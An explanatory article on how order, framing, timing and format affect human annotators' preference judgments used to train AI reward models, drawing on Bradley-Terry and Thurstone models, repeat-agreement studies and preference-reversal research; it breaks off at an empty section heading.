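# Testing human preferences for consistency: how timing, framing, order and instructions change what annotators say

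## What it means to ask for a preference under several conditions

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called annotators, to judge what the systems produce. Annotators mostly either choose the better of two answers (a pairwise comparison) or score a single answer on a scale (a rating). Developers use these judgments to train and evaluate models.

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a question about back pain. Answer A is on the left, and she reads it first and picks it. A week later she sees the same pair with the sides swapped, and she picks B. It is now unclear which answer she prefers, or whether she prefers either. Researchers test preferences for consistency by deliberately varying the order, wording, timing or answer format when they put the same items to the same people again, or to comparable groups. They then look at which judgments change and in which direction.

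### How judgments become a reward

These judgments have their largest effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to make a language model behave as people want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an earlier language model, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used all these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that outputs a single number predicting how well people will like an answer. In the last stage, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and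 a learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. No person judges the answers in this stage, so the reward model applies whatever it learned from the comparisons to answers that nobody has read.

The step from choices to scores uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a number r, its reward, and the gap between two rewards fixes how often people will choose one answer over the other:

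P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If r_A is 2 and r_B is 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians. Training searches for the rewards that make the choices people made as probable as possible, so if 73 annotators in 100 pick A, the fitted gap will be near 1.

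The formula allows only for inconsistency that comes from chance. At a gap of 1, it predicts that people pick the lower-scoring answer about one time in four. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used the formula to train simulated robots and game-playing programs from comparisons of short video clips, added a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. That lowers the probability of picking the higher-scoring answer at a gap of 1 from 0.73 to 0.71, and caps it at 0.95 however wide the gap. A random answer is equally likely to be A or B, so the two rewards are still the only things that can make one answer more likely than the other. The formula has no term for the side of the screen, the instructions or the day of the week.

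In the back-pain example, one choice of A and one choice of B give a best fit of r_A = r_B, a tie. A hundred annotators who find the answers equally good would produce the same tie as a hundred who always choose the left-hand answer, if half of the second group see A there and half see B. If the second group had all seen A on the left, A would have come out far ahead. An extended formula with a term for position can tell these cases apart. The standard formula has no such term and depends on the assumption that judgments are interchangeable whichever annotator, framing or context produced them, which Wu (2026) calls method-independence in *Aligning to Illusions*. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert doubts that this assumption holds. He lists the interface and the framing of the comparison among the things that a reward model compresses into one number.

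Reward models can also be trained directly on ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators first rate each of two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then say which answer was better and by how much, with no option for a tie. The researchers trained a regression model on the ratings, which predicts the score itself and is penalized by the squared error, and Bradley-Terry models on the comparisons. Ratings and comparisons are not interchangeable, even from the same people, because an annotator can give both answers a 3 for helpfulness and still prefer one.

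### Conditions and invariance

A condition is one way of asking for a preference, with a set wording, order, timing and answer format. A condition effect is a systematic shift in the answers when the condition changes but the items stay the same.

Order covers which option appears first on the screen and what the annotator has already judged. A middling answer may look good after three bad ones. Wording and framing cover how the instructions describe the task ("which answer is more helpful?" or "which would you rather receive?") and how the options are described. For example, a doctor can describe the same operation as having 90 per cent survival or 10 per cent mortality. Timing covers when the question is asked, how long passes before it is asked again, and how long the annotator spends on each item. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues spent three to five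 seconds on the average pair. Comparing two long answers to a medical question would take much longer.

Format is the choice between rating and comparison, along with details such as the number of points on the scale and whether annotators may declare a tie. It matters partly because people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator's scores on a five-point scale averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 per cent across annotators. A 3 from one annotator may therefore not mean the same as a 3 from another. Comparisons avoid this problem, but they don't record whether both items were poor.

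The cleanest way to look for a condition effect is an experiment that randomly assigns annotators to conditions. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) did this with five versions of a single task, labelling hate speech and offensive language, and found considerable differences between the versions in how often people applied the labels. Random assignment leaves no other systematic difference between the groups. Without it, an effect of the condition is easy to confuse with an effect of the items. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found that annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 per cent of their tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. This could be a position effect, a tendency to choose an item because of where or when it appears, or, as they note, stronger models may have happened to write more of the second answers. Showing each pair in both orders would separate the two explanations.

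A condition effect may violate what choice theorists call invariance, the requirement that equivalent descriptions of the options, and equivalent ways of asking, yield the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, treated invariance as a principle underlying the rational theory of choice and argued that people often violate it when the same decision problem is described differently. The requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference is called procedure invariance. People violate it when, for example, they choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed such reversals.

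Before a changed preference can count as an inconsistency, someone has to argue that the two ways of asking are equivalent, meaning that they should have produced the same preference. If the instructions change from "which answer is more accurate?" to "which answer is kinder?", an annotator who switches from A to B is not being inconsistent, because she has answered two different questions. Swapping the sides of the screen on which the answers appear, by contrast, gives her no reason to switch. Many real changes of condition lie somewhere between these two cases. An annotator who gets two minutes instead of ten seconds may switch because she has noticed an error in the answer she first liked, and it would be odd to count that against her.

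### Agreement, repeat agreement and validity

Researchers who collect annotations usually report how often annotators agree with one another. The training annotators for InstructGPT agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports a similar figure. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time, so researchers often convert such figures to a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On one such measure, Fleiss' kappa, the experts scored 0.43.

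Repeat agreement is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked the same question again under the same condition. Few datasets record it. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of chatbot answers a second time, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68 per cent. The rate was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and a second verdict of "about the same" also counted as a failure to match. Still, if people change about a third of their answers over three days with nothing else altered, the back-pain annotator could have switched after a week even if the sides had not been swapped. To show that order has an effect, a researcher would have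 to find that annotators switch more often when the sides are swapped than when they are not.

Even that comparison is harder to make with people than with AI judges. *FiRE* (2026), a method for evaluating translations, tested AI judges with reversed pairs but not its human annotators, because they might remember the sentences or their earlier verdicts. Annotators who repeat a remembered answer look more consistent than they are.

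Repeating a question under one condition cannot detect an effect of that condition. An annotator who always picks the left-hand answer will agree with herself perfectly as long as the sides stay the same, so high repeat agreement does not show that her choices would hold if the sides were swapped. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, compared repeat agreement with agreement across task designs in language models that labelled tweets. The median kappa was 0.91 when the same design was repeated and 0.76 when the design changed, for example when the models were asked about hate speech before offensive language. The study tested models, but the same reasoning applies to people.

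Finally, validity is whether an answer measures what the question was meant to measure. Answers can show both kinds of agreement without being valid. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant something broader. Even if she answers the same way every time, her answers won't measure what the researchers intended.

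Even unanimous judgments can reverse when the conditions change. In one case from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), three annotators saw two replies to a question about harmful effects of music and tried to predict which one a particular person had preferred. All three correctly chose reply A. Three others judged the same pair with AI-generated notes, which included a criticism of reply A's closing questions, and all three chose reply B. The researchers picked this case to illustrate how assistance can mislead, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

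Low agreement between people is compatible with perfect validity. Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Two students who disagree may each be reporting their own taste accurately. People can also disagree with each other while staying consistent in their own judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, in reversed order, their new score was never more than one point from the old. Yet agreement between annotators on overall similarity was weak, at 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale. However, one point is a lenient margin on a five-point scale, and annotators were not choosing a better answer, so the order could not favour one.

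The remaining combination, people who agree with each other but not with their earlier selves, is rarer. If a person independently picks A with probability p on each occasion, she repeats herself with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only 0.58 for p = 0.7. Two people with the same p agree with each other at exactly that rate, and two people with different values of p agree less than they repeat themselves on average. Agreement between people can therefore exceed repeat agreement only if everyone changes together. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the one naming Jacob Zuma. In January 2018, when Zuma still held office, well-informed annotators would have agreed just as firmly on the opposite choice. Their repeat agreement across the two dates would be close to zero, even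 though all their answers would be valid.

### What a changed answer may mean

No such event explains why the annotator chose A and then B. She may slightly prefer one of them and have made a mistake on one of the two days. This interpretation is the closest to the Bradley-Terry formula. If it is right, the errors should largely cancel over enough judgments, with both orders equally represented, and show which one she prefers.

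Slovic's work suggests a less convenient explanation. The answer she read first may have set the standard for judging the second, so that B seemed wordy after A's brisk list of exercises, and A seemed thin after B's careful explanation. Both choices would then be sincere, and she would have formed each preference while answering. If different procedures rank the options differently, Slovic asks of preferences, "in what sense do they exist?" Collecting more judgments would not settle this, because an average over the two orders would mix two different preferences, and someone would still have to decide which way of asking should count.

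She may also have had no view about which answer was better and clicked on the left one only because the task required a choice. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that some annotation responses express no preference at all, found an annotator who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Or she may have a firm preference about a different question, such as which answer sounds friendlier. In either case, her choices carry little or no information about the quality of medical advice, and averaging them with other people's choices will not add any.

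A single reversal is compatible with all of these accounts. They make different predictions about whether she would make the same choice again if the answers stayed on the same sides, whether she would still choose the left-hand answer when it was plainly wrong, and whether her choices on this pair fit her choices on similar pairs.

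## The view that people hold stable preferences and report them with error

The simplest account of the back-pain annotator is that she preferred the same answer all along and misreported it once. Each answer has a fixed value to her, but she never reads that value off exactly. She skims a paragraph, or gets tired, or a phrase irritates her that day. At the moment of choosing,

reported value = true value + random error

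and she picks the answer whose reported value is higher. The true values stay the same from week to week. The error changes each time and favours neither answer.

### Thurstone and random utility

The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave this idea its mathematical form in 1927, in what he called the law of comparative judgment. Experimenters had long asked people which of two weights felt heavier. Thurstone treated judgments about things that nobody can put on a scale, such as the seriousness of crimes, in the same way. He assumed that each item makes an impression that varies from occasion to occasion around an average v, following a bell curve. If the impressions of A and B vary independently and by the same amount, with standard deviation σ, then

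P(A chosen over B) = Φ((v_A − v_B) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When the averages differ by one σ, a person picks the higher item about 76 per cent of the time. The formula also works backwards: from how often people pick A, a researcher can calculate how far apart the two values are.

Economists call the general version of this view random utility theory. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) says that choices fit the theory if there is a fixed utility v and a random term ε such that people choose A over B exactly as often as v(A) + ε(A) exceeds v(B) + ε(B). The theory doesn't specify how the errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors give Thurstone's law, while errors from the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly skewed, give the Bradley-Terry formula. Reward models are usually trained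 with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the standard reward model is a random utility model.

However, the randomness can have two sources. If 70 out of 100 annotators pick A, each may pick A 70 per cent of the time, or 70 may always pick A and the other 30 always B. Only the first case involves error. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from one round of judgments, so asking the same annotators the same question again is important to this view.

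### What the view predicts

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two answers' rewards determines p, the probability that a person picks the answer she values more. If she compares the same two answers twice and her errors are independent, her choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Gap in reward | Chance of picking the higher answer (p) | Chance that two answers differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
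| 0 (a tie) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

Close pairs should therefore flip most, though this depends on the kind of error people make. *Noise in Cognition* distinguishes lapses, in which people give a response they did not intend, from errors in the estimates they form before responding. Lapses are as likely on easy pairs as on hard ones, like the 10 per cent of random answers that Christiano and colleagues built into their formula. Errors of estimation change answers mainly when the options are close.

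Flips should also be equally common in both directions. The chance of choosing A and then B is p × (1 − p), which is equal to the chance of choosing B and then A, (1 − p) × p. Even where nearly everyone prefers A, as many people should switch from A to B as from B to A.

Finally, averaging should recover the true order. If p is 0.8, one answer in five is wrong, but the majority of nine independent answers is wrong only about one time in fifty. For this to work, the errors have to be symmetrical. Suppose a person values B above A by one point on two days out of three, and A above B by three points on the other day. A is worth more to her on average, yet she chooses B twice as often as A. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, show that a related distortion can arise in choices between gambles. If a person's attitudes fluctuate and her responses also contain error,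 she can appear to avoid risk or to seek it even though she values every gamble at its average payout. They warn against inferring preferences simply from the most common choice.

### Repeated choices between gambles

Most of the evidence from asking people the same question again comes from gambles, which experimenters can describe exactly and pay out for real. In Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment, people saw ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other questions in between. Agranov and Ortoleva recount in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* that a large fraction gave different answers to the same question. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) gave subjects the same 100 pairwise choices on two occasions and used the answers to compare rival theories of risky choice. In experiments of this kind, people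 commonly change their answers to 15 to 30 per cent of repeated questions.

*Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) has perhaps the best figures for the error view. People chose between the gambles in 91 pairs and later chose again. The average person switched on slightly more than 29 per cent of the pairs, and on 48 of the pairs more than 30 per cent of people switched. Yet the majority choice changed on only four pairs, as we would expect if the individual changes are mostly error and cancel out.

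People also err less where one option is plainly better. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), subjects made 75 decisions from 15 repeated menus. About 8 per cent of them ever chose a gamble that was worse than another in every respect, and none of those did so consistently, which looks like error. But even after the researchers allowed that a changed choice might mean indifference, over 70 per cent of subjects still contradicted themselves across menus, choosing one option over another in one menu and the reverse in a different one.

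There is good evidence that people change their answers most often when two options are close in value, but closeness does not explain all of the switching. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* reports that, across a wide variety of tasks, people choose more consistently the more strongly they prefer one option, and take longer to decide when the options are close in value. Agranov and Ortoleva checked whether closeness also explained which of their hard questions produced the most switching, and their appendix shows that it mostly did not. The difference in expected utility predicted switching in only a few of their analyses, and the effect vanished among the subjects whose utilities they could estimate best. Some questions may be hard for reasons that a single number for each option does not capture.

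### Repeated judgments by annotators

Annotation has far less evidence of this kind. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported repeat agreement. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) note that existing benchmarks for AI-written text have no such data for their human annotations.

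Abercrombie and colleagues had sixteen annotators label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The annotators gave the same label 74.2 per cent of the time, ranging from 69.2 per cent for the sentiment of a text to 80.5 per cent for a grammatical task about what words refer to. Individual annotators ranged from 67.5 to 81.5 per cent. Different annotators agreed with each other 66.7 per cent of the time. This rate would have matched the repeat rate if they had all shared the same true labels and made errors at the same rate. The gap was only 7.5 points, which suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals being inconsistent. The researchers deliberately picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so both rates would probably be higher for ordinary items.

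They also tried to find out which items had caused the inconsistent answers. Two experts marked each item as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, in the hope that annotators would change their own answers on the ambiguous items, and keep their answers but disagree with each other on the subjective ones. The marks did not predict how often annotators agreed with themselves or with each other, and the experts often disagreed about the marks.

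For preferences between AI answers, the closest evidence is the three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which found 68 per cent agreement. The view predicts that weak preferences will flip more often than strong ones, and they did. But with only 46 "much better" and 29 "slightly better" judgments, the 15-point difference in flip rates has a standard error of about 11 and could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless acted on it by testing their reward models only on pairs in which people had called one answer "much better".

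Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found a larger difference between close and distant pairs. Twenty graduate students compared AI answers to 50 questions, with each pair judged in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted for 14.5 per cent of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and for 33.2 per cent when they all came from one strong model. In a separate timing study, comparing answers from the one model took 10.4 minutes on average, against 7.3 for answers from the six. However, the researchers gave the two orders of a pair to different students so that they could not rely on memory. A conflict could therefore come from error, a difference in taste or the order itself.

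*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* showed the same people both orders, and their repeated similarity scores never moved by more than a point. The eight annotators gave exactly the same score again in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. Small errors around a steady judgment would produce this pattern, although the annotators were rating similarity rather than choosing a better answer.

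### From repeat agreement to an error rate

A repeat rate understates how reliable each answer is, because either of the two answers may be the mistaken one. If each answer matches the person's usual choice with probability p, the agreement rate is, as before,

a = p² + (1 − p)²

which rearranges to

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With a = 0.68, the square root is √0.36 = 0.6, and p = 0.80. On this view, the annotators in the memory study gave their usual answer four times out of five. The same formula gives 0.85 for the "much better" judgments, 0.71 for the "slightly better" ones and 0.82 for the repeated gambles. Allowing only for sampling error, the 0.80 could be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.88. The formula also assumes only two possible answers, but people in the memory study could also say "about the same".

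A more important assumption is that p is the same for every pair. People might instead be certain about 36 per cent of pairs, which they always answer the same way, and choose at random on the other 64 per cent. They would then repeat themselves on all of the first group and half of the second, which again gives 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68, but the average p would be only 0.68. Every other mixture that yields 68 per cent agreement has an average p between 0.68 and 0.80, so 0.80 is the highest average that fits the data. Two answers per pair are not enough to show which mixture is right.

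The estimate also limits the measured accuracy of any reward model. If people give their usual answer 85 per cent of the time on clear pairs, a model that always predicted that answer would match 85 per cent of single judgments on those pairs. The memory-aware model matched 72.8 per cent, and some of its apparent mistakes will have been errors by the annotators.

### Stable averages

Averages over many people are much steadier than any one person's answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures how much people like different ways of placing advertisements in AI answers, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability was 0.975 for labeled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabeled ones. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) had 30 new participants judge how probable various inferences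 were, and their item averages correlated at 0.98 with those of the original participants. The correlation was 0.97 for another 30 people who saw slightly different wording.

The error view predicts this result, but a bias that everyone shares could also produce it. Everyone in both halves of the *LLMAdBench* data used the same interface, so any bias it introduced affected both averages. The same caution applies to AI annotators. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its judgments of 50 scientific papers more consistently than human annotators did, but it may have had the same bias each time.

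### Changes that error cannot explain

Suppose annotators judge the same pair, A and B, under two wordings of the instructions. If the error is equally large under both, about as many people should switch from A to B as from B to A. If 30 people switch from A to B and only five from B to A, chance would produce a split that lopsided less than once in 10,000 trials.

A defender of the error view can attribute a lopsided shift to a confusing second wording that made the errors larger. A group could go from 90 per cent choosing A to 60 per cent without any change in its true preference. But larger errors can only move people towards choosing each option half the time. Someone who truly prefers A will pick B at most half the time, however confused she is, so the chance that she switches from A to B cannot exceed one half. The same limit holds for someone who truly prefers B, because she picks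 A at most half the time under the first wording. If clearly more than half of a large group switches from A to B, random error of any size cannot explain the shift, and the wording must have changed the values that people report.

Changes can be orderly without having a direction in this sense. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and label what each episode does in the story. The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels were not, at 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the expert applied the same label one step earlier or later than before about twice as often as expected by chance. Shvets treats this as evidence against random error, but it may equally be error of Thurstone's kind, in which people confuse neighbours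 more often than distant items. The data also come from a single person, who had invented the labels.

Some apparent error is also repeatable. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, participants played identical choice games twice. The researchers compared how often people chose differently the second time with the rate expected if everything the known influences left unexplained were random. The results suggested a mixture of random noise and unmeasured influences that worked the same way both times.

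### Whether experience removes anomalies

Economists who defend stable preferences attribute consistent shifts in people's answers to inexperience with the task. Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but have to find out what they are. In an unfamiliar task their choices show many kinds of bias, but with enough practice and enough at stake they arrive at what Plott called "considered choices". If so, anomalies, the systematic departures from rational choice that psychologists had been collecting, should shrink with experience. Plott had already conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests could reject rational choice theory, but he kept it because no alternative accomplished as much.

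The hypothesis has real support. In *Discovered Preferences for Risky and Non-Risky Goods*, Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig (2014) show that a theory in which people learn their tastes through experience can explain why choices between gambles are unstable and why errors decline with repetition. In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel call the evidence mixed but list several experiments in which choices moved towards the rational benchmark as people gained experience. One of these, van de Kuilen's *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis*, tested whether people respond more accurately to probabilities when they face similar decisions repeatedly, see the results and have good reason to think carefully.

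By contrast, Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls experiments that he and his colleagues ran around 2000, in which violations of the standard theory often persisted after people had repeated, paid experience of the task, sometimes in a market. Researchers disagree on how to count the results. Ferreira and Gravel list a paper by Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, among those that show convergence, while Sugden cites it for violations that persisted. The 2001 paper also raises a difficulty with testing the hypothesis. Whenever an anomaly survives, a defender can say that the subjects needed more practice or more money, so it seems that no experiment can count against the theory unless someone specifies in advance how much experience is enough.

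Even if the hypothesis is correct, it gives little reason to expect that practice will make annotators' preferences consistent. People in these experiments usually saw the consequences of their choices as they practiced, for example by playing the gamble and seeing what they won. Annotators get plenty of practice, but an annotator who compares two answers about back pain never learns whether either one helped.

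Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Tversky had documented many of the anomalies, objected that Plott assumed rationality and used psychology only to explain the exceptions. He still thought that people sometimes know which of their conflicting answers is the real one. In emails that Sugden reproduces, he describes asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing the one they had, or after losing the same amount in cash. People who were asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then changed their minds after considering the lost cash. People who were asked about the cash first said they would buy a ticket, and kept to that answer when asked about the lost ticket. Kahneman took this to mean that people recognize the cash version as closer to what they want. These observations were informal, and he reported a different result for a choice between public health programmes,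 described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. In that case he wrote that "preference is gone", since people who were shown that they had answered the two versions differently could not say which answer was theirs.

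## The view that the question helps to create the preference

Kahneman's public health example is hard to explain as random error around a fixed value. From the late 1960s, psychologists collected cases of this kind and concluded that people often have no ready-made preference to report, but build one as they answer. Slovic illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches.

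Simon (2008) repeats a comparison by Payne, Bettman and Schkade, who likened this process to architecture rather than archaeology. People build a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. Payne and his colleagues described some of the ways they do this. People may start from a convenient number and adjust it, choose the option that is better on the most important attribute, or ignore whatever the options have in common.

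This view is meant to explain only some preferences. Someone who has drunk tea every morning for thirty years can report that she prefers it to coffee. Slovic has in mind choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those between jobs or surgical treatments. An annotator comparing two explanations of back pain that are new to her is closer to Slovic's cases than to the tea drinker. If she constructs her preference, she may answer very consistently while the question stays the same and shift in a predictable direction when it changes.

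### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) set out to produce in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Their earlier work suggested that people look mainly at the probabilities when they choose between bets, and mainly at the money when they price one. So they built pairs in which one bet had the better chance of winning and the other had the larger prize. In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

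In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Across six pairs, the answers fell out like this:

| | Higher price on the P bet | Higher price on the $ bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
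| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

A person who had one value for each bet and reported it without error would always choose the bet she priced higher. But when students chose the P bet, they put the higher price on the $ bet 83 per cent of the time. When they chose the $ bet, they put the higher price on the P bet only 6 per cent of the time.

Random error does not seem to explain this table. The P bet got the higher price only 11.6 per cent of the time. Random pricing errors can only move that figure towards 50 per cent, so at most 11.6 per cent of the answers can come from a true preference for the P bet. Students chose it 51 per cent of the time, so nearly everyone else would have had to choose at random. Yet they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a four-step scale from "slight" to "very strong", and those who reversed after choosing the P bet felt as strongly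 as those who did not. Choices also varied with the possible losses, which random choices would not do. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs, people chose the P bet 73 per cent of the time when the $ bet carried the larger possible loss, and 34 per cent of the time when the P bet did.

In their own test, Lichtenstein and Slovic also rejected error as the sole cause. They assumed that a share p of answers came from a true preference for the P bet, allowed different error rates for choosing and pricing, and solved for p. To fit the results of the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but that product cannot exceed 0.25.

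In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money. Each student made every choice and named every price three times, with a reminder of his earlier answers before the final round. Eleven still reversed on at least some pairs, and the experimenter then tried to persuade them to change their answers. If gentle persuasion failed, he showed them a "money pump". Suppose a student prices the $ bet at 700 points and the P bet at 400, but would rather play the P bet. The experimenter sells him the $ bet for 700 points, swaps it for the P bet, and buys that back for 400. The student is now 300 points poorer, owns no bet, and by his own answers should be willing to start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three only after seeing the money pump, and two refused to change anything. One student explained that his view of the $ bet had changed when he saw it alone "because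 it wasn't being compared with something".

### Attempts to remove the effect

Economists had reason to worry about this failure of procedure invariance. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". (Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis.) They listed thirteen objections that would make the effect irrelevant to economics, including that people behave oddly when they know the experimenter is a psychologist. They offered special incentives, controlled for income and the order of the tasks, let people declare themselves indifferent, and checked whether people were naming high prices as a bargaining tactic. Economists ran the sessions. According to Slovic, the reversals remained "much in evidence".

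To try to eliminate preference reversals, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs, and Reilly put the money on the desk in front of each participant. Reilly got a somewhat lower rate of reversals but did not eliminate them. Slovic credits two later teams (Chu and Chu; Cox and Grether) with eliminating them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, although Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether reduced them. These experiments show that people can learn to make their prices and choices consistent, but not which of the two was right beforehand, because a person under pressure to be consistent can change either one.

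### Contingent weighting

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced the source of the inconsistency by adding a sum of cash to each pair of bets as a third option. Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $8. If she also prefers $6 to the $ bet, her price of $8 was higher than what the bet is worth to her in a choice. If she prefers the $ bet to $6, and $6 to the P bet, her choices are circular. Only 10 per cent of the reversals were circular, while nearly two-thirds came from people overpricing the $ bet. "Overpricing" here means only that the price disagrees with the choice, and Slovic warns against concluding that the choice is the true preference.

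The explanation is that people give an attribute more or less weight depending on how they have to answer, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, turned into a family of models. A very simple version is

value of a bet = w × (score for payoff) + (1 − w) × (score for chance of winning)

where w depends on the task. Say that on a ten-point scale the P bet scores 2 for payoff and 9 for its chance of winning, while the $ bet scores 8 and 3. If w is 0.4 when people choose, the P bet wins by 6.2 to 5.0. If w is 0.7 when they name a price, the $ bet wins by 6.5 to 4.1. The person's opinion of a $16 prize or a 33 per cent chance has not changed at all.

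One reason for w to rise is that prices and payoffs are both in dollars. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people pricing the $ bet start from the $16 they might win and adjust down for the poor odds, but not far enough. Percentages are harder to turn into dollars, so they count for less. This account, known as scale compatibility, predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not money. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky used prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. The account also predicts reversals without gambling. Given a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent of people took the earlier payment, but when asked how much cash today each payment was worth, 75 per cent named a higher figure for the later one.

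Matching units cannot fully explain the reversals, since a quarter of the answers still reversed without money prizes. Another cause seems to be that people who have to choose look for a reason, such as one option being better on the attribute that matters most. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes. One would hold deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between them, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Judging by their answers, only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that the most important attribute counted for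 less in ratings than in choices, but for more than when people filled in a missing value or named a price.

The problem extends beyond laboratory bets, because economists use surveys of this kind to put a value on clean air or wetlands. In an experiment by Irwin and colleagues that Slovic describes, 41 per cent of people chose better air quality over a computer upgrade but put a higher cash value on the upgrade.

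### Lives saved and lives lost

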